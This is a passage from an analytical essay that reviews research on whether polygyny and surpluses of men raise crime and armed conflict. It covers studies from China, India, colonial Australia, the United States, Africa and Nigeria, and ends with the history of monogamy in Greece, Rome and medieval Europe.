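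The calculation also assumes that marriage would affect the men whom polygyny keeps single in the same way it affects the men who now marry. Andersen and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they estimate that marriage could have prevented 1,585 of the unmarried men they studied from reoffending. Bachelors in a polygynous society are likely to be poorer than husbands and may have worse prospects in other ways. The Swedish result on family risk suggests that such men could gain more from marriage than other men, but their marriages might also be less stable.

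Studies of individual men cannot show how much a ban on polygyny would change total crime. When one man marries, he may leave another without a wife, so the number of bachelors need not fall even if marriage makes him less likely to commit crime. A ban changes how many men can marry at once, as well as the incentives of men who already have a wife. Crime could fall by more than the sum of the individual effects if bachelors encourage each other to offend, or by less if the ban mainly lets women marry later. Measuring the total effect requires comparing whole populations, such as places with different numbers of men per woman.

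## What happens where men outnumber women

Few countries have banned polygyny in a way that lets researchers measure the effect on crime, so many researchers study places with more men than women. Polygyny and a shortage of women can both leave men without wives. If a village has 100 men and 100 women and ten of the men have two wives each, ten other men have none. Ten men also have none if the village has only 90 women and nobody may have a second wife. For this reason, Henrich and colleagues use male-heavy populations as evidence about polygyny.

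In the village where polygyny is legal, a man with one wife can gain another by rising in rank, so men near the top have reason to take risks. In the monogamous village with too few women, no man can have more than one wife, so only men who might not marry have that reason.

A shortage of women also improves each woman's bargaining position, because she can turn down a violent or idle man and still find another. Polygyny raises the demand for wives too, but a second wife must share her husband's land and attention, and where parents arrange marriages, her father may take much of the gain as a higher bride price. Men commit most crime, so a population with a larger share of men will have more crime per person even if no man behaves differently. Polygyny does not have this effect because it leaves the share of men unchanged.

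### Surplus men and crime in China

China launched its one-child policy in 1979. Many parents wanted a son, and ultrasound allowed them to abort girls, so by 2000 almost 120 boys were born for every 100 girls. In *Sex Ratios and Crime* (2013), Edlund, Li and colleagues compared annual arrests for violent and property crime across 30 provinces from 1988 to 2004. In that time the number of men per woman aged 16 to 25 rose from 1.02 to 1.06, and the arrest rate rose by 82 per cent.

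Migrants complicate the comparison. A young man from Sichuan who works in Beijing usually expects to marry at home, but any crime he commits is counted in Beijing's figures. Edlund and colleagues therefore gave each province a weighted average of the sex ratios in the provinces where its male residents were born. If nine-tenths of Beijing's young men were born in Beijing and a tenth in Sichuan, Beijing's average would be nine-tenths of its own ratio plus a tenth of Sichuan's.

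Their preferred estimate is that a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio, or about 0.01, raises crime by 3.4 per cent. The 4 per cent rise in the ratio would then account for about 16 per cent of the growth in arrests, which they call one-seventh, though it is closer to one-sixth. The extra men alone cannot produce an effect this large, because a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio raises men's share of the population by at most half a per cent. If men behaved as before, crime would rise by no more than that.

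Edlund and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to competition. Men in China married at about 25 on average, so most men aged 16 to 25 would have been single whatever the sex ratio, and a wife's calming influence can explain little of the change. In their model each man spends effort or money to improve his chance of winning one wife. In a large population, their formula for what each man spends simplifies to

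z × u × ln(1/u)

where z is the value of a wife to him and u is the share of men who will go without one. At 1.02 men per woman, u is 2 per cent and each man spends 0.08z. At 1.06, u is 5.7 per cent and he spends 0.16z, twice as much. Spending peaks at about 1.58 men per woman, when 37 per cent of men go without, and then falls because the odds are too poor. The model covers anything that might attract a wife, including study and saving, so it cannot predict how much of the extra effort goes into crime.

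The main problem with the Chinese estimate is that its sign depends on what the analysis holds constant. These are the results when larger provinces count for more:

| Held constant (each row adds to the one above) | Change in crime for a 1% rise in the sex ratio | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex ratios of other age groups | 2.8% | 0.8 |
| Lasting differences between provinces | 2.6% | 0.7 |
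| Changes common to all provinces in a year | −1.0% | 1.3 |
| Income, employment, inequality, urbanisation and population | −1.2% | 1.0 |
| Welfare, trade, immigration, construction and police spending | −1.7% | 1.1 |
| Each province's own trend over time | 3.4% | 1.8 |

Edlund and colleagues defend the last row by arguing that provinces were changing economically in ways their other measures miss. That is a reasonable concern in a country growing as fast as China was. But once the analysis removes each province's trend, the estimate depends on the years in which the sex ratio rose faster or more slowly than usual for that province. The ratio for a ten-year age band changes slowly, and the researchers had to project it from a single census, so little variation remains for estimating the effect. The standard error is large enough that the true effect could be no bigger than the half a per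 cent that extra men would cause by themselves.

They also checked groups whose sex ratio should not matter. Neither the ratio among children aged 10 to 15 nor the ratio among adults aged 26 to 45 had a significant effect. The result for adults is only weakly reassuring, because the estimate was 6.3, almost twice the main one, with a standard error of 4.5. It is more reassuring that the sex ratio of young adults had no significant effect on arrests for corruption, which a general crackdown on crime would probably have raised.

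The study uses every change in the sex ratio, whatever the cause, instead of relying on when or how strictly each province enforced the one-child policy. It is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the policy background might suggest.

Edlund and colleagues also found evidence that a shortage of women helps wives. In household surveys from 1989 to 1993, a 10 per cent higher sex ratio narrowed the gap between wives' and husbands' housework by 2.3 hours a week, or 13 per cent, and gave wives more say over buying appliances. In this respect, a shortage of women is a poor substitute for polygyny.

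### Impatience or the cost of marrying

A shortage of brides could lead to crime because boys who grow up among too many other boys become reckless or impatient, or because men need money to marry. Cameron, Meng and Zhang (2017), in *China's Sex Ratio and Crime*, compared the two explanations by studying 712 inmates of a men's prison in Shenzhen and 294 men outside it. All were rural migrants, and they came from 162 prefectures, the administrative level below the province.

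For each man, the researchers calculated the sex ratio in his home prefecture among people born around the same time, which reflects the company he grew up in. They also calculated the ratio among people aged 18 to 27 at the time of the study, which reflects the current competition for brides. Cameron and colleagues estimate that a rise in the sex ratio from 1.07, roughly the natural ratio at birth, to 1.14, the average current ratio in the sample, increases a man's chance of being in prison by 0.84 percentage points. That is an increase of about a third, since they put the share of Shenzhen's male migrants in prison at about 2.5 per cent.

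They measured willingness to take risks by offering the men choices between 45 yuan for certain and an even chance of winning a larger sum or nothing. Men were 5.2 percentage points more likely to gamble every time if their birth cohort had ten more boys per 100 girls. They measured patience by asking whether the men would rather have money in one month or a larger amount in seven. Men from places with more current competition for brides were more impatient, but impatient men were no more likely to be in prison once the analysis controlled for education, marriage and similar factors. Risk-taking and neuroticism did predict imprisonment, but together they accounted for only about 9 per cent of the effect of the sex ratio.

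Cameron and colleagues conclude that the cost of marrying matters most. A bride's family often expects the groom to provide an apartment and a cash gift of around 100,000 yuan, or 15,000 dollars. In their comparison, the prisoners made about 252,000 yuan a year more from illegal work than the other migrants earned legally. An increase of ten men per 100 women raised an unmarried man's chance of being in prison by 1.8 percentage points, while the effect on married men was not statistically significant.

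This fits the theory of male competition well, except that these men seem to be calculating rather than reckless. The evidence is indirect, though, because the 91 per cent is only what the behavioural traits fail to explain, and the researchers did not ask whether the men had stolen or sold drugs in order to marry.

The claim that the effect is limited to crimes that pay is also doubtful. It was tested only among prisoners. Those from places with more competition were more likely to be in prison for economic crime, but no more or less likely to be there for violent crime. If the number of prisoners rises by a third and the violent share stays the same, the number of violent prisoners also rises by a third. Robbery counts as both economic and violent crime, which blurs the comparison further.

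This study gives stronger evidence than the provincial study that the sex ratio affects crime. It compares men from different prefectures in the same province, and prefecture sex ratios in cohorts born before the policy were almost unrelated to those in cohorts born after it (a correlation of 0.05). If the ratios reflected an old local culture that also led to crime, they should have been similar in both periods. Cameron and colleagues then used only the variation in sex ratios linked to how many children local rules allowed and how long ago the county had acquired an ultrasound machine. The estimated effect was larger but less precise. These methods are valid only if strict birth control affected crime solely through the sex ratio, but strict areas also had more only children, who may have grown up differently as a result.

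### Murder in India and convicts in Australia

In *Crime, Gender, and Society in India*, Drèze and Khera (2000) examined murder rates across Indian districts in 1981 and found markedly fewer murders in districts with more women per man. Murder was also less common where literacy was higher, but had no significant relation to poverty or urbanisation. Raj and Reddy (2023), in *Understanding Homicides in India*, found the same link with the sex ratio in more recent data, but districts with higher literacy had more homicide. Because the literacy correlation reversed between the two studies, it is hard to know which of these correlations reflects a cause.

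Drèze and Khera suggest that a patriarchal culture may produce both the shortage of women and the murders. Families who value sons far above daughters let more girls die, and the same families may be more willing to use violence to defend their honour or control women. If so, adding women to a district without changing its culture would do little to reduce murder.

Colonial Australia comes closer to an experiment. Between 1787 and 1868 Britain transported 132,308 convict men and 24,960 convict women there, about 5.3 men for each woman. The authorities decided where convicts lived according to the need for labour, so violent men could not choose to live in places without women. *Men. Male-biased sex ratios and masculinity norms* (Baranov, De Haas and Grosjean, 2023) compares areas within the same state by the sex ratio of their convicts. Today, areas where the ratio was one standard deviation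 higher have 8.8 per cent more assaults, 12.8 per cent more sexual assaults and 20.2 per cent more male suicides, but no difference in non-violent crime. More of their men also served in the First World War.

There is evidence against the idea that these areas inherited the convicts' criminal habits. Baranov and colleagues control for the number of convicts in each area, and point out that Britain had transported most of them for a first offence, usually petty theft. If the convicts had passed on their habits, these areas would be expected to have more theft, but their rates of non-violent crime are no different. The researchers argue that competition for women created norms about how men should behave, which parents and schoolmates then passed on. Boys in these areas are still more likely to be bullied at school, but girls are not.

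The Australian results are good evidence that a severe shortage of women can have lasting effects on men. They are less useful for testing whether men respond to how much they currently stand to gain from competing. The areas with the most men in colonial times are no longer short of women, so men there now fight more without having more to gain from it. If norms last this long, a country that limited every man to one wife might also have to wait generations for the full benefit.

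### The rival theory that violence rises when men are scarce

According to mating-market theory, the scarcer sex gets more of what it wants. Where women are few, a man has to offer commitment to attract a partner, and he has reason to keep her because another would be hard to find. Men can have several partners without committing to any of them where men are few. The theory therefore predicts more courtship, more sexual rivalry and more violence where women are plentiful, the opposite of what the Chinese studies found.

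Every child has one father and one mother, so men have fewer children on average than women do when men outnumber women. If 100 women have four children each, the average man has five children when there are 80 men and 3.3 when there are 120. A man who leaves his family to look for another partner can expect to gain less when he has many rivals, so he may do better to stay and help raise the children he has. Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder (2014) report in *Too many men* that, in models built on this logic, a surplus of males increases male competition only in limited circumstances, chiefly where one male can monopolise several mates.

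They also assembled data on 15 mostly small-scale societies to see how Im, the measure of men's reproductive inequality, varied with the sex ratio. On their fitted line, Im falls from 0.38 at 0.8 men per woman to 0.22 at 1.2, which means inequality among men was greater where there were more women per man. The data are also compatible with no relation or a positive one, and the researchers describe the result as mainly illustrative.

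The observation that men can compete peacefully is more persuasive. Schacht and colleagues describe how Yanomamö men in Venezuela violently raid other villages for wives, while Kipsigis men in Kenya accumulate wealth to attract wives and Makushi men in Guyana work for the bride's family.

The same review covered research on sex ratios and crime and found no consistent evidence that more men meant more violence. A UC Davis news release, *Male-dominated societies are not more violent, study says*, went further and reported that rape, sexual assault and homicide are lower where men outnumber women. The review's conclusion is safer to rely on, since a lack of consistent evidence that more men means more violence doesn't show that it means less. Barber (2011), *Marriage Markets and Mating Aggression Help Explain Societal Differences in Violent Crime*, does support the stronger claim, with more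 murder, rape and assault found in countries where men are relatively scarce.

The best data on marriage come from the United States. Schacht and Kramer (2016), in *Patterns of Family Formation in Response to Sex Ratio Variation*, analysed 2,800 counties, controlling for income, education and state. The share of women who were married was about 6 percentage points higher in counties with 110 men per 100 women aged 15 to 45 than in counties with 90. The share of men who were married was about 1.7 points higher. The difference for men is small, but a shortage of wives alone should have lowered their marriage rate. Fewer children were born outside marriage in the counties with more men. Schacht also found lower rates of violent crime in these counties, according to the University of Utah's *More than a few good men*.

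None of these comparisons can establish that a scarcity of men causes violence, because places run short of men for reasons that may themselves produce crime. Men leave towns that lack jobs, go to prison, or die young. Murder also removes men, but it can explain only a little of the shortage, since even a very high rate of 50 per 100,000 men a year would kill 1.5 per cent of them over 30 years. Prison and emigration could remove many more. The American studies would be much more convincing if something unrelated to local conditions had determined which counties lost men, as the colonial authorities' decisions determined where Australia's convicts lived.

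### Bachelors in China, Japan and Taiwan

Gaddy and colleagues point out that China has a smaller share of unmarried men than Japan or Taiwan, which weakens the claim that China's crime comes from its large number of permanent bachelors. Japan has many men who never marry and is well known for its low crime.

The share of men who stay single depends on how many women marry as well as on the ratio of men to women. If a country has 110 men per 100 women and 98 of the women marry, about 11 per cent of the men stay single. If a country has equal numbers of men and women but only 80 per cent of the women marry, 20 per cent of the men stay single. Almost all women in China marry, so it can have a larger shortage of women than another country and still have a smaller share of bachelors.

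The number of bachelors is therefore a poor measure of competition. A man who does not want to marry, or who lives where many women don't want to either, has little reason to steal for a bride price. In the lottery model, men compete hard even when only 6 per cent will lose, because nobody knows in advance who that will be. The objection thus weakens the claim that bachelors as such cause crime more than the claim that competition for wives causes it.

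Men born in 2000, when the surplus of boys was already near 20 per cent, are only in their mid-twenties, so nobody will know until the 2040s how many of them stay single for life. The shortage of wives may turn out smaller than birth figures imply if men marry younger women or bring brides from abroad, as Edlund and colleagues say South Korean men can.

### How both sets of results could be right

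The Chinese and American results differ most clearly on marriage. In American counties with more men relative to women, men are slightly more likely to be married. But across 2,871 Chinese counties, Edlund and colleagues found that where the sex ratio was 10 per cent higher, the share of men who had never married was about 1.3 percentage points higher. According to the theory of male competition, a shortage of women leads to crime by making wives harder to get. If men in male-heavy American counties find wives as easily as men elsewhere, the theory does not predict more crime there.

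American men may be able to respond to a shortage of women by deciding to settle down, because many of them were single by choice. In rural China nearly everyone already wanted to marry, so a shortage could only leave more men unmarried. The American comparison also includes many counties where women outnumber men, while the Chinese studies mostly compare a moderate surplus of men with a larger one.

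It also matters whether women can choose their husbands. Schacht and Kramer studied the United States partly because women there do. A woman who chooses for herself can favor a kind man and reject a violent one. Parents who choose for her may care more about whether the groom owns an apartment, in which case the shortage of women favors men with money, however they got it. Schacht and Kramer note that in parts of India, men's control over women seems to have tightened as women became scarcer. Some surplus men, such as those who go to Alaska for a few months' work, are not looking for a wife.

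A place can also have both fewer bachelors and more violence. According to Baranov and colleagues, earlier work by Grosjean and Khattar on the same Australian history found that a surplus of men went with higher marriage rates and more leisure for women. Men could become more committed husbands and still be more aggressive towards other men.

Studies of China also seem to disagree. Schacht and Kramer cite research that found unmarried men in male-heavy areas to be shy, withdrawn and prone to depression but no more violent than others. Cameron and colleagues estimate a rise of a few percentage points in the chance of prison, so most bachelors could be withdrawn while a small minority turned to theft or drug dealing.

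The effects of a surplus of men may not be a reliable guide to the effects of polygyny. A cross-cultural study by the anthropologist Melvin Ember, which Schacht and colleagues cite, found that polygyny as a norm is most common where women outnumber men. In the census research, a surplus of brides also allows some men to have several wives without leaving others unmarried. Polygynous societies may therefore have more in common with the American counties where men are scarce than with rural China. In that case, the risk of violence would come less from men who cannot find a wife than from men who compete for several. Limiting men to one wife could still reduce violence by removing the incentive to compete for more, even if it did not help any bachelor marry.

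## Studies linking polygyny to crime and armed conflict

Comparing places where polygyny is common with places where it is rare is a more direct test than studying surpluses of men, but these places also tend to differ in wealth, government and much else.

### Unmarried men and national crime rates

Henrich and colleagues first found that countries with more polygyny have more unmarried men, then tested whether countries with more unmarried men have more crime. Both steps use data from Kanazawa and Still, whose polygyny score counts general polygyny as 3 and general monogamy as 0. A country where 70 per cent of people belong to a culture with general polygyny, and the rest to one with general monogamy, scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

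The second step was to regress national rates of rape, murder, assault, theft and fraud on the share of men over 15 who were unmarried, with the same controls as in the first. The share of unmarried men was the only consistent predictor across all five crimes, though it was only marginally significant for assault. Adding it raised the explained variance from 33 to 45 per cent for rape, from 12 to 24 per cent for murder, and by about 5 per cent for the other three crimes.

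These gains are moderate. Unmarried men account for slightly less than a fifth of the differences in rape that the other variables leave unexplained, and about a seventh of those in murder. The gains in explained variance do not show how much crime would fall if more men married.

Young populations, already a problem for the first step, could produce much of this association. Suppose every man marries at 25 and men under 25 commit three times as many crimes as older men. If a fifth of men are under 25 in one country and a third in another, the second country has 19 per cent more crime per man and a much larger share of unmarried men, even though marriage has no effect on crime. Henrich and colleagues argue that crime is unlikely to cause men to forgo marriage, but that does not rule out a common cause such as age.

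The two steps together also don't establish a link between polygyny and crime. Countries can have many single men because their people are young or marry late, and those countries could account for the whole association between single men and crime. Henrich and colleagues say their warning about crude scores and country averages applies to both steps.

### Polygyny and civil war

Kanazawa (2009), in *Evolutionary psychological foundations of civil wars*, used the same kind of score to make a much bolder claim. He argued that a shortage of available women is the ultimate cause of conflict between groups. He reasoned that human minds evolved before states existed, so the shortage should lead to civil wars but not to wars between states, which leaders with several mates run through bureaucracies. He found that countries with more polygyny had more civil war but not more interstate war. He wrote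 that polygyny explained more of the variation in civil war than democracy did in interstate war, and he proposed it as the "first law" of conflict between groups.

The comparison with democracy is misleading. The well-known finding is that two democracies almost never fight each other, which is a fact about pairs of countries. Kanazawa analysed countries one at a time, so his data could not show it. Gleditsch, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2011), in *Polygyny or Misogyny?*, raise this and several other objections:

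- His war records run from 1816 to 1980, but the democracy data he cites cover only a few years after 1960.
- In his analysis economic development has no bearing on civil war, although it is one of the most consistent predictors in other research.
- He did not share his data, so they could not reproduce his polygyny scores.

The scores come from the *Encyclopedia of World Cultures*, which does not rate how common polygyny is. Kanazawa treated the Kurds as polygynous, but according to their entry, few men can afford even two wives. He treated the Turks as monogamous, although their entry does not mention polygyny and there are many reports of it among them. The same objection applies to the 2012 regressions, which use a score built the same way from the same encyclopedia.

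Gleditsch and colleagues ran their own test on ethnic groups, since Kanazawa's theory is about what happens within groups. They recorded whether each group became involved in a new civil conflict in a given year, which gave 24,393 observations, and marked a group as polygynous if the encyclopedia's index listed it under polygyny. Converting their coefficients into odds gives these results:

| Characteristic | Odds of a new conflict, relative to other groups | 95% interval |
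| --- | --- | --- |
| Group practises polygyny | 1.2 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| State allows polygyny by law | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Group has no share of state power | 3.3 | 2.0 to 5.4 |
| Group recently lost some of its power | 5.1 | 2.5 to 10.3 |

They conclude that polygynous groups are no more likely to fight, but the estimate is too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. It is compatible with polygyny tripling the odds of fighting or halving them. There is stronger evidence that political exclusion matters more than the law on polygyny. Kanazawa's theory gives no reason why a state's law should matter when a group's own practice does not.

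Gleditsch and colleagues then asked whether the treatment of women explains the link between legal polygyny and civil war. States that allowed polygyny had 2.3 times the odds of an ethnic civil war. The researchers then added an index of women's political, social and economic rights, which runs from 0 to 1. A country that scored 0.25 higher on the index had less than half the odds of war, and the law on polygyny no longer made a significant difference. They argue that societies in which men dominate women also accept violence more readily, and that legal polygyny is only one sign of that dominance.

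This test has two problems. Data on women's rights begin in 1981, so adding the index cut the number of observations from 5,186 to 2,134. In that shorter period, the law on polygyny was not a significant predictor even without the index, so the smaller sample explains part of the change. Women's rights may also be a step between polygyny and war rather than a rival cause. Henrich and colleagues argue that competition for wives leads men to control their daughters and sisters. If they are right, holding women's rights constant removes some of the effect of polygyny.

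Krieger and Renner (2018), in *A cautionary tale on polygyny, conflict and gender inequality*, repeated and extended the analysis with data on 123 countries from 1981 to 2011. They found partial support for both sides, since polygyny and gender inequality each helped to explain the onset of internal conflict, but they cautioned that the results are sensitive. In a follow-up, *Polygyny and conflict*, Hug, Wucherpfennig and others found that polygynous groups' involvement in civil conflict depends on whether they are represented in government. If so, a count of polygynous groups that ignores representation could easily show no effect on average.

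### Attacks on neighbouring groups in Africa

Civil war is a demanding test of whether polygyny leads to conflict, because a rebellion needs money, organisation and a political cause. Single men with few prospects might find it easier to raid neighbouring groups. Koos and Neupert-Wentz (2020) tested this idea in *Polygynous Neighbors, Excess Men, and Intergroup Conflict in Rural Africa*. They studied ethnic groups instead of countries, and used the locations of conflicts between groups to check whether violence was more common near polygynous groups.

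Koos and Neupert-Wentz report strong support for the idea that having polygynous neighbours leads to more conflict. To test whether the link was causal, they used records of precolonial marriage customs, which recent fighting cannot have changed, and controlled for other differences between groups. In the Afrobarometer, an opinion survey, young men from polygynous groups felt more unequally treated, were more frustrated and were readier to use violence than young men from monogamous groups. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers all young men in the two kinds of group. It would be more convincing if the difference were confined to men who had trouble finding a wife.

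The main result is in dispute. In *Does polygyny cause intergroup conflict?* (2022), Ash recalculated and moved the study's buffers (the zones drawn on a map to match conflicts to places) and counted deaths instead of conflict events. Some of these tests supported the original result, but others led Ash to question it. In their reply, *Theory as guide to the analysis of polygyny and conflict* (2023), Koos and Neupert-Wentz object that deaths are hard to count accurately and that some of the tests had too little statistical power.

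They have a point about deaths, because a handful of massacres can decide the result. Ten cattle raids that kill one person each count as ten events and ten deaths, while one massacre of 200 people counts as one event and 200 deaths. Poor men raiding for cattle are also more likely to be behind the small raids than the massacres. Still, if the link with polygyny holds only for the number of events, polygyny may explain a good deal of raiding but little of the worst violence.

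### Other reasons for the association

Remoteness could explain much of the evidence so far. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that the rural areas least exposed to norms in favour of monogamy may also be the furthest from the institutions that keep armed conflict down. Controlling for a country's income or type of government does not rule this out, because remoteness varies within countries. Wealth inequality is another possible common cause, since it can affect both how many men take several wives and how likely people are to fight.

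The measures of polygyny are also too broad. Most of these studies give one code to a whole ethnic group, sometimes from descriptions that are many decades old. In Nigeria, for example, all but two of the 95 ethnic groups in Murdock's records allowed polygyny, so a map of customs would show almost the whole country as polygynous. But surveys in 2008 and 2013 found no man with several wives in 39 per cent of the local samples. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, but they can also create a false one if the descriptions are less accurate for remote groups.

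War may cause polygyny as well. Gleditsch and colleagues cite a review of studies in which societies that lost many men in war had more polygyny. Widows often married a dead husband's brother. Where war has left more women than men, polygyny need not leave any man single. Kanazawa's analysis is especially open to this objection, because the encyclopedia he used appeared in the 1990s, after all the wars he counted. Precolonial records avoid the most direct form of this problem, but a group that was often at war in 1880 may have had more polygyny then and more violent neighbours ever since.

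### Rainfall, marriage and Boko Haram

To get past these problems, researchers need a factor that changes men's marriage prospects in some places and not others, for reasons unrelated to violence. Rexer (2022), in *The Brides of Boko Haram*, used past rainfall in Nigeria as that factor. Boko Haram is an Islamist group that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, and the conflict has killed more than 20,000 people. The group has kidnapped large numbers of girls and offered wives to its recruits. Good Authority's *Here's why so many people join Boko Haram despite its notorious violence* describes fieldwork in the region, where economic hardship had left many young men unable to marry and the group arranged wives for them.

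A groom in northern Nigeria pays a bride price to his wife's family. Rexer's argument is that good rains while a girl is growing up make her family better off, so her parents can afford to wait for a higher offer. In the 2019 working paper, Rexer models the lowest price they will accept as

y × exp(β × V)

where y is what the girl earns for the family while she is unmarried, V is the value of waiting another year for a better offer, and β is how much the parents care about the future. Waiting is worth more where polygyny is common, because rich married men may also make offers.

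Suppose exp(β × V) is 5 in a monogamous village and 8 in a polygynous one. If y is 10, parents will accept a bride price of 50 in the first village and 80 in the second. If good rains raise y to 12, these prices rise to 60 and 96. A young man who can pay 90 can still marry in the monogamous village, but in the polygynous village a richer man now outbids him. Good rains should therefore leave more poor men single where polygyny is common.

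Rexer tested this with 1,768 survey clusters, each roughly a village or neighbourhood, and counted Boko Haram's killings within 20 kilometres of each one. He used a Gini coefficient to measure inequality in the number of wives men had. The coefficient is 0 when all men have the same number and approaches 1 when one man has all the wives. He also calculated how far rainfall had departed from normal when the women in each cluster were aged 12 to 16. His instrumental variables analysis uses only the extra effect of this rainfall in polygynous clusters compared with monogamous ones. He held constant the rainfall itself, whether the cluster has polygyny, and the weather around the time of the survey.

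In the main analysis, a one-unit rise in this rainfall measure, which covers most of the range in the data, raised the Gini by 12.8 points more in polygynous clusters than in other clusters, and Boko Haram's killings by 20.1 more deaths a year. Dividing the two gives about 1.6 extra deaths a year for each Gini point, compared with an average of 7.6 deaths. Other versions of the analysis gave between 0.7 and 1.6.

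Several checks support the argument. Rainfall before the girls were 12 had no effect on marriage and little or none on violence. Spending on weddings rose by 70 to 90 per cent in polygynous areas after good rains in adolescence, but did not change in monogamous ones. Abductions also rose in polygynous areas. This is much better evidence of cause than the comparisons of countries, because past rain is unlikely to reflect a warlike culture.

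The size of the effect is less certain. Comparing only clusters within the same state cut the estimated effect of rainfall on deaths by more than half, from 20.1 to 9.7. With controls for both state and ethnic homeland, the link between rainfall and marriage became too weak for the method to be fully reliable. Rexer also found that the rainfall measure was related to wealth inequality. He controlled for this, but if rain affects violence through wealth, the whole effect cannot be attributed to marriage. He also assumes that killings near a village reflect how many of its men joined, although fighters can travel.

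Some clusters may be mislabelled here too, because a cluster counts as polygynous if any man in the sample has more than one wife, and the samples average only about 18 men. If 5 per cent of a village's men have several wives, there is a 40 per cent chance that a sample of 18 includes none of them. Rexer reports similar results with other cut-offs and with the larger sample of women.

The Gini can be high without polygyny. In a village where nobody has two wives, it equals the share of men who are single, so a monogamous village in which half the men are single scores 0.5. The Gini averaged 0.50 across all clusters in 2008 and 0.54 in 2013, and the average was similar in clusters with and without polygyny. Men also married about three years earlier in polygynous clusters. Rexer's results therefore show that rising prices reduce poor men's chances of marrying more in polygynous villages. They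 do not show that these villages have more bachelors in general, which fits the census evidence.

Rexer also found no link between the rainfall measure and riots or fighting by communal militias. He explains that these militias, unlike Boko Haram, lack the money and territory to recruit men by offering them wives. This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the account of neighbouring groups. If men who cannot afford to marry raid their neighbours, militia fighting should have risen too. Taken at face value, the Nigerian results mean that frustrated bachelors become dangerous mainly when an organised group is ready to use them.

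### Too few wives or too high a price

Many of these studies do not separate two reasons why polygyny might lead to violence: some men cannot marry because other men have taken the available women, and some can marry only after paying more than they can easily earn. *In Plain Sight* (Hudson and Matfess 2017) compares bride price to a flat tax that can rise suddenly. A price of ten cattle takes half the herd of a family with 20 animals and a tenth of the herd of a family with 100. If the price rises to 15, the poorer family must give up three-quarters of its herd. Its son may have to wait years to marry or find the animals some other way.

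A shortage of women and a high bride price often go together. When women are scarce, their families can ask for more until enough men can no longer afford to marry. But the price can also rise without a shortage. If a village has equal numbers of men and women and nobody has two wives, every man may still marry eventually after the price doubles from 10 cattle to 20, but a young man who can save two cattle a year would have to wait ten years instead of five. And where elders decide who marries, young men may go without wives even if the payment is small.

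Evidence on cattle raiding fits the second reason better. Henrich and colleagues report that among the Kuria of Tanzania, young men without sisters are much more likely to raid for cattle. A sister's marriage brings in cattle that her brother can use to pay for his own. Men with and without sisters face the same shortage of women, so the shortage alone cannot explain why those without sisters raid more. Glowacki and Wrangham's *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* describes the Nyangatom, East African herders among whom marriage also requires a large payment and men risk death in raids for livestock.

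If census data show that nearly all men in polygynous places eventually marry, that is evidence against the claim that a shortage of wives leaves many men bachelors for life. The price explanation could still hold, because a man who marries at 28 may have spent his twenties trying to raise the money. Rexer's evidence cannot separate the two explanations, since the same rainfall raised spending on weddings and left more men single.

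The two explanations also suggest different remedies. A ban on polygyny would leave more women for other men and should also lower the bride price, since married men would no longer be bidding. A limit on the price alone would make it easier for poor men to pay but would not increase the number of available brides. If an enforced limit reduced cattle raiding while polygyny continued, the price was probably the main problem. The Chinese men who turned to crime while facing demands for an apartment and a large cash gift were already limited by law to one wife.

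## The historical spread of monogamous marriage

Athens and Rome limited men to one wife more than 2,000 years ago, but China banned second wives only about 75 years ago. If the theory that monogamy limits competition among men is right, violence should have fallen after the rule took hold, and monogamous societies should then have gained an advantage over their neighbours.

### One wife in Greece and Rome

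Greek and Roman men could have only one wife at a time, and custom discouraged them from living with a concubine while married. Scheidel (2009) stresses in *A peculiar institution?* that the rule applied even to rulers, unlike the marriage customs of Egypt and Babylon. This is the earliest known case of monogamy imposed on everyone. The Greeks of the historical period regarded polygamy as a barbarian custom or the mark of a tyrant.

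Under the rule, a married man could still legally have sex with his own slaves or with prostitutes. Divorce was easy, so he could also marry several women in succession. Scheidel concludes that marriage was monogamous while mating stayed polygynous for men who could afford it.

A rich man's extra partners usually leave other men with fewer. Greek and Roman citizens avoided this among themselves by taking women from elsewhere. Suppose a city has 100 citizen men and 100 citizen women, and the ten richest men each have a wife and two slave women captured abroad. Every citizen can still marry, but male slaves and men in the places the women came from lose out.

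Scheidel thinks this arrangement probably strengthened cohesion among citizens, as the theory of male competition predicts. But it may have moved the competition elsewhere instead of reducing it. He notes that unequal access to women can also lead men to cooperate in attacking other groups, to capture women or the wealth needed to obtain them. If we count slaves as well as citizens, the rule may not have made men's reproduction any more equal.

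Athens temporarily allowed bigamy in the late fifth century BCE, after the Peloponnesian War had killed many of its men. This fits the idea that the rule of monogamy existed to give each citizen a wife, since a shortage of men made the rule less necessary for that purpose.

### Why the rule began there

Rich men in Homer's poems have several women, so Greek monogamy probably has a beginning that historians could explain. Scheidel considers whether it began after the palace kingdoms of Greece collapsed around 1200 BCE. Few men in the poorer communities that followed could have supported a second wife, and having only one could have become a rule as citizens gained a say in government. However, egalitarian ideals appear in the record only after new aristocracies had formed. If those aristocrats could afford more wives, something must have stopped them from marrying more than one.

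The classicist Susan Lape, whom Scheidel quotes at length, attributes monogamy in Athens to the laws of Solon in the early sixth century BC. Solon excluded illegitimate children from the family, which made keeping a concubine less useful to an aristocrat. Lape argues that the laws also gave Athenian men something in common. Her account resembles Alexander's idea of levelling.

The idea that monogamy was imposed to limit competition among men fits Athens much better than Rome. Roman citizens were less equal than those of some Greek cities, and there is no sign that Rome ever had a polygamous tradition to abolish. City-states in other parts of the world did not usually adopt monogamy. Greek and Roman cities both depended on large numbers of citizens to fight, which might have persuaded the rich to accept a limit on wives, but many polygynous peoples also depended on large numbers of men to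 fight. Scheidel concludes that the evidence cannot confirm any general theory of how the rule began. The rule also did not guarantee peace among the powerful, since leading Romans fought a series of civil wars in the last century of the Republic.

### Betzig's argument that elites stayed polygynous

Laura Betzig believes that monogamous marriage made little difference to powerful men until industrialisation. Betzig (1995), in *Medieval monogamy*, argues that medieval lords, like Roman ones, married one woman and had sex with as many as they could afford. The limit of one wife did matter for inheritance. A family gave its eldest son a wife, who produced legitimate heirs, and often kept the younger sons unmarried so that they would have none. These younger sons still had sex, and many of them entered the Church.

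If Betzig is right, the monogamy rule decided who inherited an estate but did little to equalise reproduction among men. The argument from male competition would then fail at its first step for most of European history.

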